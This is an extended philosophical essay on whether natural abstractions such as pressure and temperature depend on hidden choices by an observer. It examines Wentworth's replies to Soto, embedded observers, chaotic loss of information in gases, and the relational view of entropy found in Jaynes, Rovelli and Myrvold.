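# Embedded observers as a defence of natural abstractions against the charge of hidden observer choices

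## Why are natural abstractions accused of depending on the observer?

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that the physical world favours some high-level concepts, such as "pressure", "tree" or "gear", over others, strongly enough that very different minds will end up using roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), has developed the idea since about 2019. It matters for alignment because people care about trees, cars and other people, and a machine whose concepts were wholly different from ours would be hard to instruct and inspect. The conjecture is also closely related to the long philosophical debate over "natural kinds", which concerns whether our categories follow real divisions in nature or only human convenience.

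Critics answer that a concept looks favoured only after someone has decided what can be observed and what is worth predicting. Defenders reply that observers are physical too, so the laws that govern a gas also govern the eyes and instruments pointed at it, and so determine what anyone can observe and ask. Whether this reply works depends on exactly what the critics have shown.

### One gas, many descriptions

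A litre of air in a rigid, insulated box holds roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules. If we treat them as points, a complete description of the air lists three numbers for each molecule's position and three for its velocity. This description is called a microstate, and nobody has ever written one down.

People instead sort microstates into groups. For example, one group might contain every microstate with a total energy between 151 and 152 joules, the next every microstate between 152 and 153, and so on. A sorting of all microstates into non-overlapping groups is called a partition, and each group is a macrostate. Coarse-graining means describing the gas only by its macrostate, ignoring differences between microstates in the same group.

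These definitions don't require a partition to be sensible. The microstates can be sorted by whether a particular molecule is in the left or right half of the box, or by whether the millionth decimal digit of its speed is odd or even. Each sorting gives a valid partition with two macrostates. Partitions like these vastly outnumber the ones in textbooks, and the dispute is about what, if anything, makes the textbook ones special.

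The obvious reason to describe a gas by its energy, volume and number of molecules is that they are useful for prediction. Someone who wants to know the pressure on the walls an hour from now can calculate it, for point molecules, as two thirds of the energy divided by the volume, so 152 joules in a litre gives about 101,000 pascals. Knowing the number of molecules gives the temperature as well. The other 10²³ or so numbers describing the molecules would not noticeably improve either prediction. Together, these three quantities are a summary statistic, meaning a quantity that keeps all the information in some data that bears on a stated question.

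Statisticians call this a sufficient statistic, and Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, give the standard definition. Let x be the data and y the thing to be inferred. Then T(x) is sufficient when

P(y | x) = P(y | T(x)),

so that anyone who knows T(x) can ignore the rest of x without changing the odds on y. A minimal sufficient statistic throws away as much as possible: it can be computed from any other sufficient statistic. Both definitions contain a y, and someone has to supply it.

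### A claim about the world and a claim about minds

Wentworth's *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) states the conjecture in two parts. First, for most physical systems, the information relevant "far away" from the system has many fewer dimensions than the system itself. Second, a wide variety of cognitive architectures will learn approximately the same low-dimensional summaries, which are also the ones people use. A natural abstraction is therefore a low-dimensional summary that a wide range of minds is expected to use because of how the world is built.

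The gas best shows the mechanism behind the part about the world. Each collision between molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. If the factor were ten, an error in the twentieth decimal place would swamp the prediction after twenty collisions, and a molecule of air goes through several billion collisions a second. Within a tiny fraction of a second, nearly everything an observer knew about individual molecules is useless. Only the quantities that collisions leave unchanged stay useful: the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth concludes that it makes no difference whether the observer is "a human or a superintelligence or an alien", because these few parameters summarise everything that helps to predict the gas after a short time.

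Wentworth's Topos Institute slides, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, quantify "low-dimensional" for an example system using the singular values of a covariance matrix. Each singular value measures how strongly one independent combination of the system's variables moves together with variables elsewhere. The first three are 598,000, 121 and 0.19, so almost everything that carries over a distance lies along a single direction.

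The part about minds needs a further argument. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a summary and critique of Wentworth's programme, reconstructs it with the example of a mouse running from a cat. Noise obscures the motion of each of the cat's hairs before it could affect the mouse in any way the mouse could predict, but the cat's position and direction have stable effects. An animal with quite different aims would also need to track position and direction. If most minds must predict similar things, and few summaries help predict them, most minds should settle on similar summaries.

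One of these claims can be true without the other. Chan, Lang and Jenner also discuss the example of a spinning gear. Its rotation speed and its temperature can both be estimated from almost any patch of the metal, so both are good candidates for a summary, as is any weighted mixture of the two. Even if the world compresses well, one mind could in principle track speed and temperature while another tracks two odd mixtures of them. Wentworth thinks the abstractions minds actually use form a roughly discrete set, with little in between. That is a substantial extra claim, and the evidence on it is mixed. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if the candidate meanings were not already few. But Chan, Lang and Jenner cite experiments in which neural networks with the same architecture, trained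 on the same data in the same order, learned different internal representations.

Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) is sceptical that minds with different senses and goals converge on the same abstractions, but that is a separate dispute. The charge of circularity is more fundamental because it threatens the claim about the world as well as the claim about convergence.

### Good for which question?

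Wentworth ran into this difficulty early. *What is Abstraction?* constructs an abstract model from a detailed "concrete" model of some system and a class of queries. A query is the quantity an observer is trying to predict or control. For the gas, one query might be whether the pressure is 12 torr, the volume one cubic metre and the temperature 110 kelvin. The abstract model keeps exactly the information that bears on the queries and discards the rest.

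This works well for a gas, but Wentworth's other examples are messier. When someone tells a friend "I'm going to play tennis", the friend can make decent guesses about whether the speaker will answer the phone in the next hour, or whether a racket will hit a fuzzy ball. Wentworth found it hard to delimit the class of queries here, and fell back on whatever statements change in probability when the friend hears the sentence. He likewise defines the queries for a street map of New York as whatever one can work out from the map.

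Wentworth recognised that this looked like "cheating". If the queries can be whatever the map carries information about, then anything is an abstract map of anything. The parity of one digit in a molecule's speed would perfectly summarise the gas for questions about that parity, and pressure would be useless for answering them.

To avoid this problem, Wentworth proposed looking for *large* sets of queries that all need roughly the same information. On this view, the territory determines which sets these are. In the comments, a reader tested this with the example of two friends whose only goal is to maximise the number of DNA strings whose MD5 hash is prime. MD5 is a scrambling function that turns any text into a number of fixed length. For these two, "has a prime hash" is a valuable concept. Wentworth accepted the point as technically true but thought it less important than it looks, because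 writing DNA as a string of four symbols helps with a very wide variety of goals, while the hash helps with very few.

That seems right about DNA, but it is less clear that it gets rid of the observer. Any partition with a thousand macrostates settles exactly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ yes-or-no questions about the microstate, whether the groups are bands of energy or the output of a hash. Since partitions of the same size settle equally many questions, "large" has to mean large among the questions that somebody might want to ask, which brings back a judgement about which questions count. Wentworth's own example, that one can compute any later macroscopic measurement from macroscopic starting conditions, also relies on this judgement, because it limits the queries to macroscopic ones in advance.

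Physicists' standard method of coarse-graining has the same structure. In renormalization, physicists replace small blocks of a system with single averaged variables, check how the parameters of the equations change, and repeat. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick treat this as a special case of distilling desired information from unwanted noise. The desired information is typically about large-scale features that physicists can measure, and the noise is the microscopic detail that they do not observe, so the distinction depends on an observer who wants some information and not the rest.

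### Soto's circle

In February 2024 Martín Soto, another AI safety researcher, turned this into an explicit charge of circularity. A defender who holds that pressure is a privileged way to describe the air in a room might argue that pressure follows easily from temperature. But this presupposes temperature, which is itself a partition of the microstates. The defender might instead argue that pressure helps to predict whether a person can survive in the room. But this presupposes an interest in a different partition, the one that divides microstates with a living person from microstates with a dead one. Either way, the defender justifies one partition by relying on another that somebody has already chosen. Soto argued that there is no way to motivate pressure from the microstates alone.

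Soto also offered an explanation for why the circle is so hard to notice. Pressure is easy for people to track and can easily kill them, because a living body is itself a large-scale pattern, and the partition that defines it shares a great deal of information with the partition by pressure. For the same reason, the exact position of one electron is hard to track and almost never decides whether anyone lives. People therefore find that the things they can detect are mostly the things that matter to them, and take this as a sign of an orderly world. Soto went on to suggest that there could be observers built on partitions that look like noise to us. If so, they too would find that the things they can detect are mostly the things that matter to them.

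The argument seems plainly correct about a bare collection of microstates, which has no preferred partition. But physics also supplies a law of motion. Under that law, the energy of an isolated gas stays constant, while the chosen molecule keeps moving between left and right. This difference between partitioning by energy and partitioning by the molecule's position doesn't seem to depend on anyone's interests.

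The argument from chaos gives the defender of natural abstractions some support, but less than it first appears to. In classical mechanics an exact microstate fixes the past as well as the future, so anyone who knew the exact microstate at one o'clock could run the laws backwards and work out which half of the box the molecule occupied at noon. That information is still in the gas, just as the energy is. But recovering it would take extremely precise measurements, whereas a slightly wrong measurement still gives nearly the right energy. The argument therefore singles out the energy only if precision is limited. *The Plan* includes such a limit, because it starts with an observer who has at least some uncertainty about the initial conditions, as "even a superintelligence would". This assumption is modest, but it is still about observers. It also takes for granted that a "slightly wrong" measurement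 is one slightly off in position and velocity, when someone could describe the same gas in other variables.

### Which variables, and how far is far?

How simple a system looks depends on the variables used to describe it. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick show how much the right variables can simplify a model. Suppose a microphone records air pressure at n successive moments, and a statistician wants a model of these readings that includes interactions between pairs of them. In general, the model needs (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 parameters, which is 501,501 for a thousand readings. If only neighbouring moments interact, the number drops to 2n, or 2,000. If the same rule also holds at every moment, three parameters are enough. But this reduction depends on describing the sound as readings at successive moments. If the statistician instead uses arbitrary combinations of the readings, the neighbour-to-neighbour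 pattern generally disappears. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick write that "the result will generally be a mess" for someone who sees only generic functions of the underlying variables.

The most developed mathematics on Wentworth's side makes its assumption about variables openly. Wentworth and Lorell imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them by different hidden variables. They then define a "natural latent" as a hidden variable that meets two conditions:

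- Mediation: given its value, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: its value can be worked out from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Temperature is the standard example of a natural abstraction. Two well-separated chunks of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, so it can be measured from either one. Once it is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives no further information about the other.

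They prove that if Alice's variable meets both conditions, it is a function of any variable of Bob's that also accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. This is because Bob's variable must carry all the information X₁ and X₂ share, and anything that can be computed from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone is shared. The converse holds too. Bob might have chosen X₁ or X₂ itself, so Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of his only if it can be computed from each. The result also survives small violations of the conditions, which matters because hardly any real system meets them exactly.

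This is a real theorem about agreement between minds, but it assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on the observables, on the predictions, and on how to split the observables into X₁ and X₂. The split matters. Suppose the state of each chunk consists of the common temperature plus some noise of its own. The same pair of chunks can be described with two new variables, one holding the temperature and the first chunk's noise, the other holding only the second chunk's noise. Together the new variables carry the same information as the old ones, but the second no longer reveals the temperature, so temperature is no longer a natural latent. If the two noise terms are independent of each other and of the temperature, the new variables have nothing in common for a latent to explain.

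Deciding what counts as "far away" involves a similar choice. In the slides from the Topos Institute, each variable simply comes with a set of others that count as "nearby". Chan, Lang and Jenner give a careful proof of a related result that Wentworth calls the telephone theorem, after the party game of passing a whispered message down a line. The theorem concerns a chain of variables in which each depends on the earlier ones only through the one immediately before it. Information about the first variable can never increase along the chain or fall below zero, so it must level off. The information that remains then passes from link to link almost perfectly. Space and time suggest how to lay out the chain for a gas, but it is much harder to say what the links would be for the sentence about tennis.

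Critics can therefore point to three choices behind the claim that pressure is a natural abstraction: which variables describe the gas, what counts as far away from it, and which queries the summary has to answer. Calling these choices "hidden" is slightly unfair, since Wentworth and Lorell state their assumptions openly, but none of the three follows from a list of microstates. The embedded-observer reply mainly addresses the variables and the queries. An observer made of ordinary matter cannot pick its variables at will, since only some features of the world ever affect it, and defenders hope that the same physics also limits what it could want to know. The reply helps less with distance, because what counts as far away depends on which parts of the world act directly on which others, and this has to be settled before anyone can say where an observer is.

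## How does the embedded-observer reply work, step by step?

The embedded-observer reply starts from a fact that most formal theories of rational agents leave out: an agent is part of the world it is trying to predict. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use two characters to contrast an agent outside its world with one inside it. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, and nothing in the game can alter his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to understand and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Because she is smaller than that world, she has no room for an accurate, detailed model of it and has to think in terms of high-level things like tables and chairs, although her size doesn't determine which ones.

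The best-known formal model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, an idealised learner devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also compares it to a person playing a video game, because nothing in the environment can overwrite AIXI's way of choosing actions. AIXI could not exist inside any of the environments it considers, since they are all computable and AIXI isn't.

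The screen matters for the charge of circularity because somebody designed it. The game could have displayed the pressure of a gas, which half of the box a certain molecule is in, or the parity of some digit of its speed, all without changing the physics of the game world. Likewise, a theorist writes down AIXI's possible observations as part of its definition, before the agent does anything. If real observers were like this, Soto would be right, because whoever designed the interface would have picked the partitions. But nobody designed an interface for Emmy. She learns only what light, heat and pressure do to the matter she is made of.

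### The argument in order

Wentworth's version of the reply is spread over the 2024 exchange with Soto and an earlier podcast interview with Daniel Filan, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, from 2022. Put in order, it runs roughly as follows:

1. An observer is a physical subsystem of the world, under the same laws as the thing it observes.
2. It learns about the rest of the world only through channels, meaning physical interactions through which some variables of the world affect it.
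3. Every channel has finite precision, so many different microstates have the same effect on the observer.
4. In a chaotic system such as a gas, the differences that a channel misses soon swamp everything the observer knew, apart from a few conserved quantities.
5. So physics determines which partitions the observer can tell apart, and which of them stay useful. The observer doesn't pick them.

The partitions that an observer can tell apart through its channels are its accessible set, or S for short.

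The bacterium *E. coli*, one of Wentworth's favourite examples of a simple agent, has a very small S. Molecules on the cell's surface react to sugar, and the cell tracks whether the concentration has been rising or falling. If it has been rising, the cell swims on; otherwise it tumbles on the spot and sets off in a random direction. The cell has to follow the trend over time because its measurements are so noisy at this scale, but this is enough to bring a tray of bacteria to a sugar cube. In this respect S contains little more than "rising" and "not rising". The bacterium could not choose to track the position of one particular sugar molecule instead, since nothing in the cell responds to that position.

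Demski and Garrabrant's account of embedded agents makes channels an awkward point for the reply. One of the four marks they list is that an embedded agent does *not* have well-defined input and output channels. One of their reasons is that a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which makes it unclear where the agent's inputs and outputs are. I don't think this defeats the reply, because light strikes a retina whether or not anyone can say exactly where the observer begins.

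But S belongs to an observer, so its contents depend on where the observer ends and the world begins. A person with a barometer can distinguish pressures that they couldn't without it, and physics doesn't determine whether the barometer is part of the observer or part of the world. Wentworth told Filan that no physically fundamental barrier surrounds an agent, and that the boundary is itself an abstraction. The reply therefore relies on one abstraction, the observer, to explain the others.

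### The exchange over one molecule

In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) put the objection to Wentworth, suggesting that someone who cared about the exact position of one particle would have no use for pressure.

Wentworth answered that pressure would still be natural for this person. Suppose they want to predict the particle's position from earlier measurements of the same gas. Unless the two times are very close together, pressure, temperature and volume summarise nearly all the information the earlier state contains about the later one. The particle's position is part of the later state, so the same three quantities also summarise the available information about it. Wentworth allowed one exception, for a person who wants to know only the tenth binary digit of the position. No earlier measurement would help them do better than guessing, so the best summary is empty.

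Soto didn't accept this. The gas is symmetric between its particles, so someone who wants to track a particular particle learns nothing about its position from the pressure.

Both of them have a point, because a sufficient statistic need not be a minimal one. Pressure, temperature and volume together are sufficient for predicting the particle's later position. The shape of the box alone is also sufficient, because as far as anyone can predict, the particle is equally likely to be anywhere inside it. The odds that it will be in a given half of the box are 50:50 at any pressure, so the loophole for the tenth digit applies to this question too. Wentworth's example shows that caring about the particle would not give anyone a better summary of the gas, but it doesn't show that such a person would have any reason to use pressure.

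Wentworth's next answer is central to the reply: "Roughly speaking, you don't get to pick which macrostates to track." What people can observe determines what they can distinguish, and their only remaining choice is to discard some of that information. Wentworth argued that, for a gas, the finite precision of the observations already picks out pressure, volume and temperature. Someone can't simply choose to track one particle instead, because predicting its position much later would take extremely precise measurements now.

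Soto then restated the position in terms of S. An observer's senses limit which partitions it can track, and it can choose only which of this information to discard. Pressure, volume and temperature are natural for that observer because they keep almost all the information in S, or almost all of what S contains about something it wants to predict. Observers with different senses would have a different S, and so possibly different summaries. If natural abstractions are summaries for predicting a particular thing, they may also depend on the observer's goals. An observer that wants to track something it cannot work out from S cannot do so, though Soto added that evolution would tend to produce goals that fit S. When Soto asked whether he disagreed with any of this, Wentworth replied, "Yup, that all sounds right."

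That is a large concession. Wentworth also argued that intelligent observers can build instruments and so come to share most of their abstractions anyway, but this is a claim about what such observers do, and it doesn't follow from their being embedded.

### How quickly air loses the details

Wentworth's answer depends heavily on chaos, and a rough calculation for air shows how strong the chaos is. If we treat the molecules in the litre box as hard balls 0.37 nanometres across, then at room temperature and ordinary pressure a molecule travels about 66 nanometres between collisions, or roughly 180 times its diameter, in about 0.14 nanoseconds.

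Now suppose that an observer's estimate of a molecule's position is off to one side by a tiny distance δ. At the next collision the molecule strikes its neighbour at a slightly different point on a curved surface, so it leaves at a slightly different angle from the one the observer predicts. The smaller the balls, the more sharply their surfaces curve and the larger the error in the angle. The molecule then flies along this wrong line for the whole distance to its next collision. If d is the diameter and ℓ the distance between collisions, the new error is about

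δ′ ≈ 1.4 × (ℓ/d) × δ ≈ 250 δ.

The factor of 1.4 allows for both molecules recoiling. It varies from collision to collision, but the error typically grows a few hundredfold each time.

Suppose an observer could locate the molecule to within 10⁻¹² of its own diameter. After one collision the error would be 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of a diameter, after three about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, and after five about one whole diameter. The observer could then no longer tell whether the molecule will hit or miss the next one in its path. Six collisions take less than a nanosecond. Predictions from real measurements would fail even sooner, because in quantum mechanics a molecule cannot have both a position and a velocity anywhere near this sharp.

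Physicists have studied this growth in much more detail. *Kinetic Theory Estimates for the Kolmogorov-Sinai Entropy and the Largest Lyapunov Exponents* follows two almost identical paths of a particle bouncing among fixed balls, and describes each collision with an equation like the one for reflection in a curved mirror. For a gas in which every molecule moves, *Largest Lyapunov Exponent for Many Particle Systems at Low Densities* calculates how fast nearby trajectories separate and compares the result with computer simulations of hard spheres. In both cases the separation grows exponentially.

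Better instruments help little. Predicting one more collision, about 0.14 nanoseconds further ahead, requires 250 times the precision, or about 2.4 more decimal digits. Predicting the molecules one second ahead would take around 17 billion digits for every position and velocity. By contrast, a one per cent error in the total energy is still one per cent an hour later.

*maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* considers a random function that takes a million binary digits and returns yes or no. Someone who knows all but fifty of the digits can predict the answer almost no better than a coin toss, because the missing digits leave about 10¹⁵ possibilities and almost exactly half of them give "yes". Nearly all functions with many inputs behave like this, whether or not they describe a gas. The total energy of a gas is a rare exception because it is a sum, and leaving out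 fifty of 10²² molecules hardly changes it.

None of this removes anything from S, however. Chaos limits what an old measurement reveals about a later time, but it doesn't prevent a new one. People watching a speck of dust drift in a sunbeam know where it is at each moment, even though they can't predict its path. If a detector could follow one molecule in the same way, "left half or right half" would be in its S. The channels determine what is in S, and chaos determines which parts of it are still useful after a delay. Wentworth's remark about not getting to pick macrostates conflates these two effects.

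### Why should an observer be imprecise?

The calculation assumes that the observer starts with some error, and in the AXRP interview Filan asked where this error comes from. In a deterministic world that never merges two different states into one, chaos makes each billiard ball's path depend on the exact earlier positions of the others. In a sense, each ball's path is an extremely good measurement of the other balls. The question is why an observer, which is part of the same physical system, doesn't end up with an equally good record.

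Wentworth replied that information is lost between the world and the observation, even if the world as a whole loses nothing. He used a toy system whose state is one long binary number. At each step, its ten leading digits start to depend on one more digit of the starting state. After ninety steps they depend on the first hundred digits, but they are too few to store all that information.

This explains how an observer can be imprecise in a deterministic world, but not why it must be. Wentworth appealed partly to experience. The marks on a ruler are only so close together, and anyone can compare a person's guesses about the balls with measurements accurate to a nanometre. Wentworth granted that someone might start out with a perfect measurement by accident, and that such a world would be coherent, but it isn't the one we observe.

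Wentworth also argued that the atoms in one person can't encode both their own states and the states of everything else in the universe, unless the rest of the universe has some extremely simple structure. That is true, but it doesn't rule out encoding the state of a litre of air. A human body contains about 280,000 atoms for every molecule in the box, which is more than enough to record the gas to a few digits.

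Chaos makes the size argument much stronger. If every atom in a person's body could store one digit about the gas, the person could predict its molecules for about three microseconds. But this limit depends on the observer's size. The Earth has about 10⁵⁰ atoms, more than enough to store the digits for an hour's forecast. A planet-sized observer still couldn't make that forecast, because no known channel could deliver those digits. The finite-precision premise is therefore very well supported by what we know about measurement, but being part of the world doesn't guarantee it.

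### Three different conclusions

Suppose that all the premises are true. There are at least three conclusions someone might want to draw from them:

- Observers don't freely choose their variables.
- All observers have the same variables.
- The variables are special whether or not any observers exist.

The premises support the claim that observers don't freely choose their partitions. Neither a person nor the bacterium can decide to see the parity of a digit in a molecule's speed. This answers one version of Soto's charge, that a partition is privileged only because somebody has decided to privilege it.

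The premises don't show that all observers have the same variables, because each premise is about one observer at a time. Biology determines who each person's mother is, but people have different mothers. In the same way, physics can determine each observer's S even if S differs between observers. The bacterium and a person reading a barometer both satisfy every premise, though they have very little in common. When Filan asked which agents were supposed to share natural abstractions, Wentworth said that the mathematics didn't yet address the question.

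In *The Plan*, Wentworth later claims that a gas has the same few useful parameters whoever is looking at it, which sounds much closer to this conclusion. The chaos argument supports a shared limit on prediction. If observers know positions and velocities only imprecisely, and must rely on measurements made some time ago, none of them, human or alien, can predict more about the gas than its energy, volume and number of molecules allow. But an observer can fall far short of that limit, as the bacterium does, and two observers who fall short need not track the same things.

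The theorem from Wentworth and Lorell narrows the gap somewhat. It requires its two agents to agree on some observables, but not on all the observables that either has. Two observers with different senses could therefore be sure of sharing a concept if it met the conditions for a natural latent within the part of the world they both observe and make the same predictions about. The theorem guarantees nothing if they have no observables in common.

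Even if all observers agreed on the variables, that would not show that the variables are independent of observers. If every observer were much larger than a molecule, they might all average over molecules only because of their size. Independence doesn't guarantee agreement either. Energy is conserved whether or not anyone observes it, but many observers have no way of measuring the energy of a gas.

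Wentworth's *Three Kinds Of Ontological Foundations* (2025) distinguishes arguments that concepts will translate between agents, arguments about the structure of the environment, and arguments about the structure of minds. It classes the gas argument as one about the environment, on the grounds that chaos wiping out all but a few summary statistics is a fact about how the gas moves. But this argument assumes imprecise measurements, just as the one in *The Plan* does. The embedded-observer reply cannot remove this dependence on an observer, because it explains S by the physics of the observer's body and instruments, and without an observer there is no S to explain. To show that energy is special in a world without observers, a defender would have to argue from the gas's behaviour alone.

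## Do physical couplings make the choice of variables objective?

Thermodynamics provides the best precedent for the embedded-observer reply. Physicists have argued since the 1870s about entropy, whose value depends on how someone sorts the microstates, yet engineers use it to calculate how much work a real machine can do. If entropy can depend on a choice of variables without depending on anyone's opinion, perhaps an observer's accessible set can too.

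### Entropy needs a list of variables

The physicist Carlo Rovelli gives a definition that makes this dependence explicit. As Rovelli (2015), in *Is Time's Arrow Perspectival?*, sets it up, we start with a list of observables A₁, A₂ and so on, each of which has a definite value in every microstate. Two microstates belong to the same macrostate if they agree on everything in the list. The entropy of a microstate s is then the logarithm of the size of its macrostate:

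S(s) = log [volume of all microstates s′ with Aₙ(s′) = Aₙ(s) for every n].

"Volume" here means volume in phase space, which has one axis for each number in the complete description of the system. Multiplying by Boltzmann's constant gives the entropy in joules per kelvin.

In a toy gas, the entropy depends heavily on which observables are on the list. The gas has ten numbered molecules, and a microstate records only which half of the box each one is in, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 microstates. All ten molecules start on the left. If the only observable is the number of molecules on the left, just one microstate fits and the entropy is log 1 = 0. If the only observable is the position of molecule number 7, 512 microstates fit and the entropy is log 512, or about 6.2. When the molecules have spread out to five on each side, the entropy by the first observable has risen to log 252, or about 5.5,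 but by the second it is still 6.2.

Energy is different, because each microstate has an energy of its own, whatever else anyone groups it with.

### Jaynes and the experimenter's freedom

In *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965), the physicist E. T. Jaynes concluded that entropy is "anthropomorphic", a description he credited to Eugene Wigner. His example is a crystal of Rochelle salt. One set of experiments might vary the crystal's temperature and pressure. Another might vary its temperature, its strain in one direction and its electric polarisation. The two sets lead to different entropy functions, so it is meaningless to ask for "the entropy of the crystal" without specifying the variables.

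Nearly thirty years later, Jaynes (1992), a physicist, added in *The Gibbs Paradox* that two experimenters can assign different entropies to the same microstate without either making a mistake. Experimenters are free to choose their variables. This sounds like Soto's charge.

But Jaynes required the chosen variables to have reproducible connections with one another, such as an equation of state. Pressure, volume and temperature meet this condition, since for a fixed amount of gas any two of them determine the third. The parity of a digit in one molecule's speed has no such connection with anything an experimenter can measure. Jaynes also interpreted the size of a macrostate both as a measure of how ignorant the experimenter is of the microstate and as a measure of how much the experimenter can control it by adjusting only the usual variables. The second interpretation is much more useful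 to a defender of natural abstractions, because control is a physical matter.

### Air behind two kinds of piston

Rovelli takes up that physical reading. On his view, a system's macroscopic variables are the ones through which it interacts with something else. He argues that they can't be a matter of knowledge, because a hot cup of tea cools regardless of what anyone knows about its molecules.

His example is a box of air. If the air pushes on an ordinary piston, oxygen and nitrogen molecules push on it in the same way, and only the total volume matters. If the box instead has two pistons with filters, one permeable to oxygen and the other to nitrogen, the two gases can expand separately, so describing the same air requires more variables and a different entropy function.

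The difference is easy to calculate for one mole of air at 298 kelvin, treated as 21 per cent oxygen and 79 per cent nitrogen. At the start, the oxygen fills 21 per cent of a box and the nitrogen fills the rest at the same pressure, with a partition between them. If someone simply removes the partition, the gases mix, but the total volume, temperature and pressure stay the same, and an ordinary piston in the wall doesn't move.

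Suppose instead that the two filtered pistons stand side by side where the partition was. Nitrogen passes freely through one of them, so only the oxygen pushes it, and the oxygen can drive it all the way to the far end of the box. The nitrogen drives the other piston in the opposite direction. If both pistons move slowly, and the surroundings supply enough heat to keep the temperature steady, the work is

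oxygen: 0.21 × RT × ln(1/0.21) ≈ 812 joules

nitrogen: 0.79 × RT × ln(1/0.79) ≈ 461 joules,

where R is the gas constant, 8.314 joules per kelvin per mole. The total is about 1,273 joules. Dividing by the temperature gives the entropy of mixing:

ΔS = −R [0.21 ln 0.21 + 0.79 ln 0.79] ≈ 4.27 joules per kelvin per mole.

For the litre box of air, the work is about 52 joules, enough to lift a one-kilogram bag of sugar five metres. With the ordinary piston, the work is zero, although the gas ends up as the same well-mixed air.

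Knowledge alone makes no difference to these figures. A chemist who knows all about oxygen but has only the ordinary piston gets no work from the mixing, while someone who has never heard of oxygen but whose machine happens to contain the filters will see the weight rise. This would appear to violate the second law of thermodynamics, because 1,273 joules of heat turn entirely into work while the gas starts and finishes at the same temperature, pressure and volume. Jaynes describes the same kind of trick with two imaginary forms of argon that nobody can yet tell apart, and he advises the victim to look for a variable they have overlooked.

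Jaynes and Rovelli therefore disagree less about the physics than their language suggests. In Jaynes's story, people learn of the two argons by discovering a material that separates them, and the same material lets them extract the work. In *Why do we remember the past and not the future?* (2014), Rovelli goes further and treats information itself as a physical correlation. Suppose the sky can be blue or grey and a brain can be in either of two corresponding states, which makes four combinations. If light from the sky ensures that only the two matching combinations occur, the brain has log₂ 4 − log₂ 2 = 1 bit of information about the sky. On this account, an observer's knowledge is a physical fact, just like which pistons are in the box.

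### Relative in the way velocity is

In *The layers that build up the notion of time* (2021), Rovelli argues more generally that any macroscopic description of a system is relative to a second physical system, which interacts with the first through a fairly small number of variables. Velocity is relative in a similar way. A train passenger can be moving at 30 metres per second relative to the platform and be at rest relative to the seat, and both velocities are physical facts that don't depend on what the passenger thinks. Likewise, the entropy of mixing is zero relative to the ordinary piston and 4.27 joules per kelvin relative to the filtered pair.

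The philosopher Wayne Myrvold, in *Statistical mechanics and thermodynamics* (2011), finds an early version of this view in James Clerk Maxwell. According to Myrvold, Maxwell held that the distinction between heat and work depends on our means of tracking and moving molecules. Heat, on this account, is energy in motions too small, numerous and irregular for us to follow, and a being who could follow them would have no use for the distinction. Myrvold calls such concepts "means-relative". They can vary between agents, but he thinks it misleading to call them subjective, because the limits on what an agent can do are physical.

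Maxwell also pointed out that two gases now thought identical might later turn out to be separable. Oxygen is a real example. It has three stable isotopes, so even with the filtered pistons we miss some entropy of mixing that we could access with a finer filter. Myrvold says that if people could keep refining their control for ever, there would be no absolute answer to how much two states differ in entropy.

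Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, defend the objectivity of thermodynamics against a demanding standard from the philosopher Robert Nozick, that a feature is more objective the less it varies between perspectives. Entropy does badly by this standard. Alice, who can separate two gases, finds that mixing them in equal amounts raises the entropy by R ln 2 per mole, while Bob, who can't, finds no change. But in special relativity the time between two events also varies between observers, and everyone still agrees on how much time passes in a given reference frame. Robertson and Prunkl seem right to conclude that such quantities are less fundamental than invariant ones but no less objective.

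Robertson and Prunkl are more confident than Myrvold that some limits hold for everyone. Maxwell thought that only our inability to manipulate individual molecules stops us from violating the second law. Robertson and Prunkl note that researchers can now manipulate them, and that this hasn't raised the maximum efficiency of engines. Myrvold thinks that nobody has yet derived the stronger law from independent physical principles, and that Maxwell's position should still be considered. If Robertson and Prunkl are right, at least part of thermodynamics doesn't depend on which pistons an observer has.

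One weak point in the comparison with velocity is that entropies don't convert as freely between observers. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert the passenger's velocity from one frame to the other and back. Robertson and Prunkl cite work showing how to recover Bob's description from Alice's, but Bob can't recover hers, because the temperature, pressure and total volume he uses don't determine how much of each gas there is. This asymmetry helps the defender of natural abstractions a little, since it makes Alice's variables better than Bob's and not just different. But not every pair of observers has it. In the case of the Rochelle salt, neither the pressure nor the polarisation determines the other.

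The other weakness is more serious. The passenger has a velocity relative to the seat, the platform and the Moon. All of these velocities are objective, but physics doesn't favour any of them. Similarly, a partition can be defined by a coupling to a piston rather than by somebody's interests, but that doesn't give it the favoured status that the natural abstraction hypothesis requires.

Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026), in *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational*, argue that "objective" versus "subjective" is too coarse a division for thermodynamics, and distinguish the epistemic, the relational and the means-relative. These distinctions are useful here because pressure can be relational without being a matter of belief.

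### Who fits the pistons?

In a laboratory, a person chooses the physical couplings. If someone bought filters to separate oxygen from nitrogen, the resulting variables are physical, but they were chosen to serve that person's interest. Myrvold writes in *The science of ΘΔcs* (2020) that the designation of some variables as the ones an agent can manipulate is not part of fundamental physics and "must be added".

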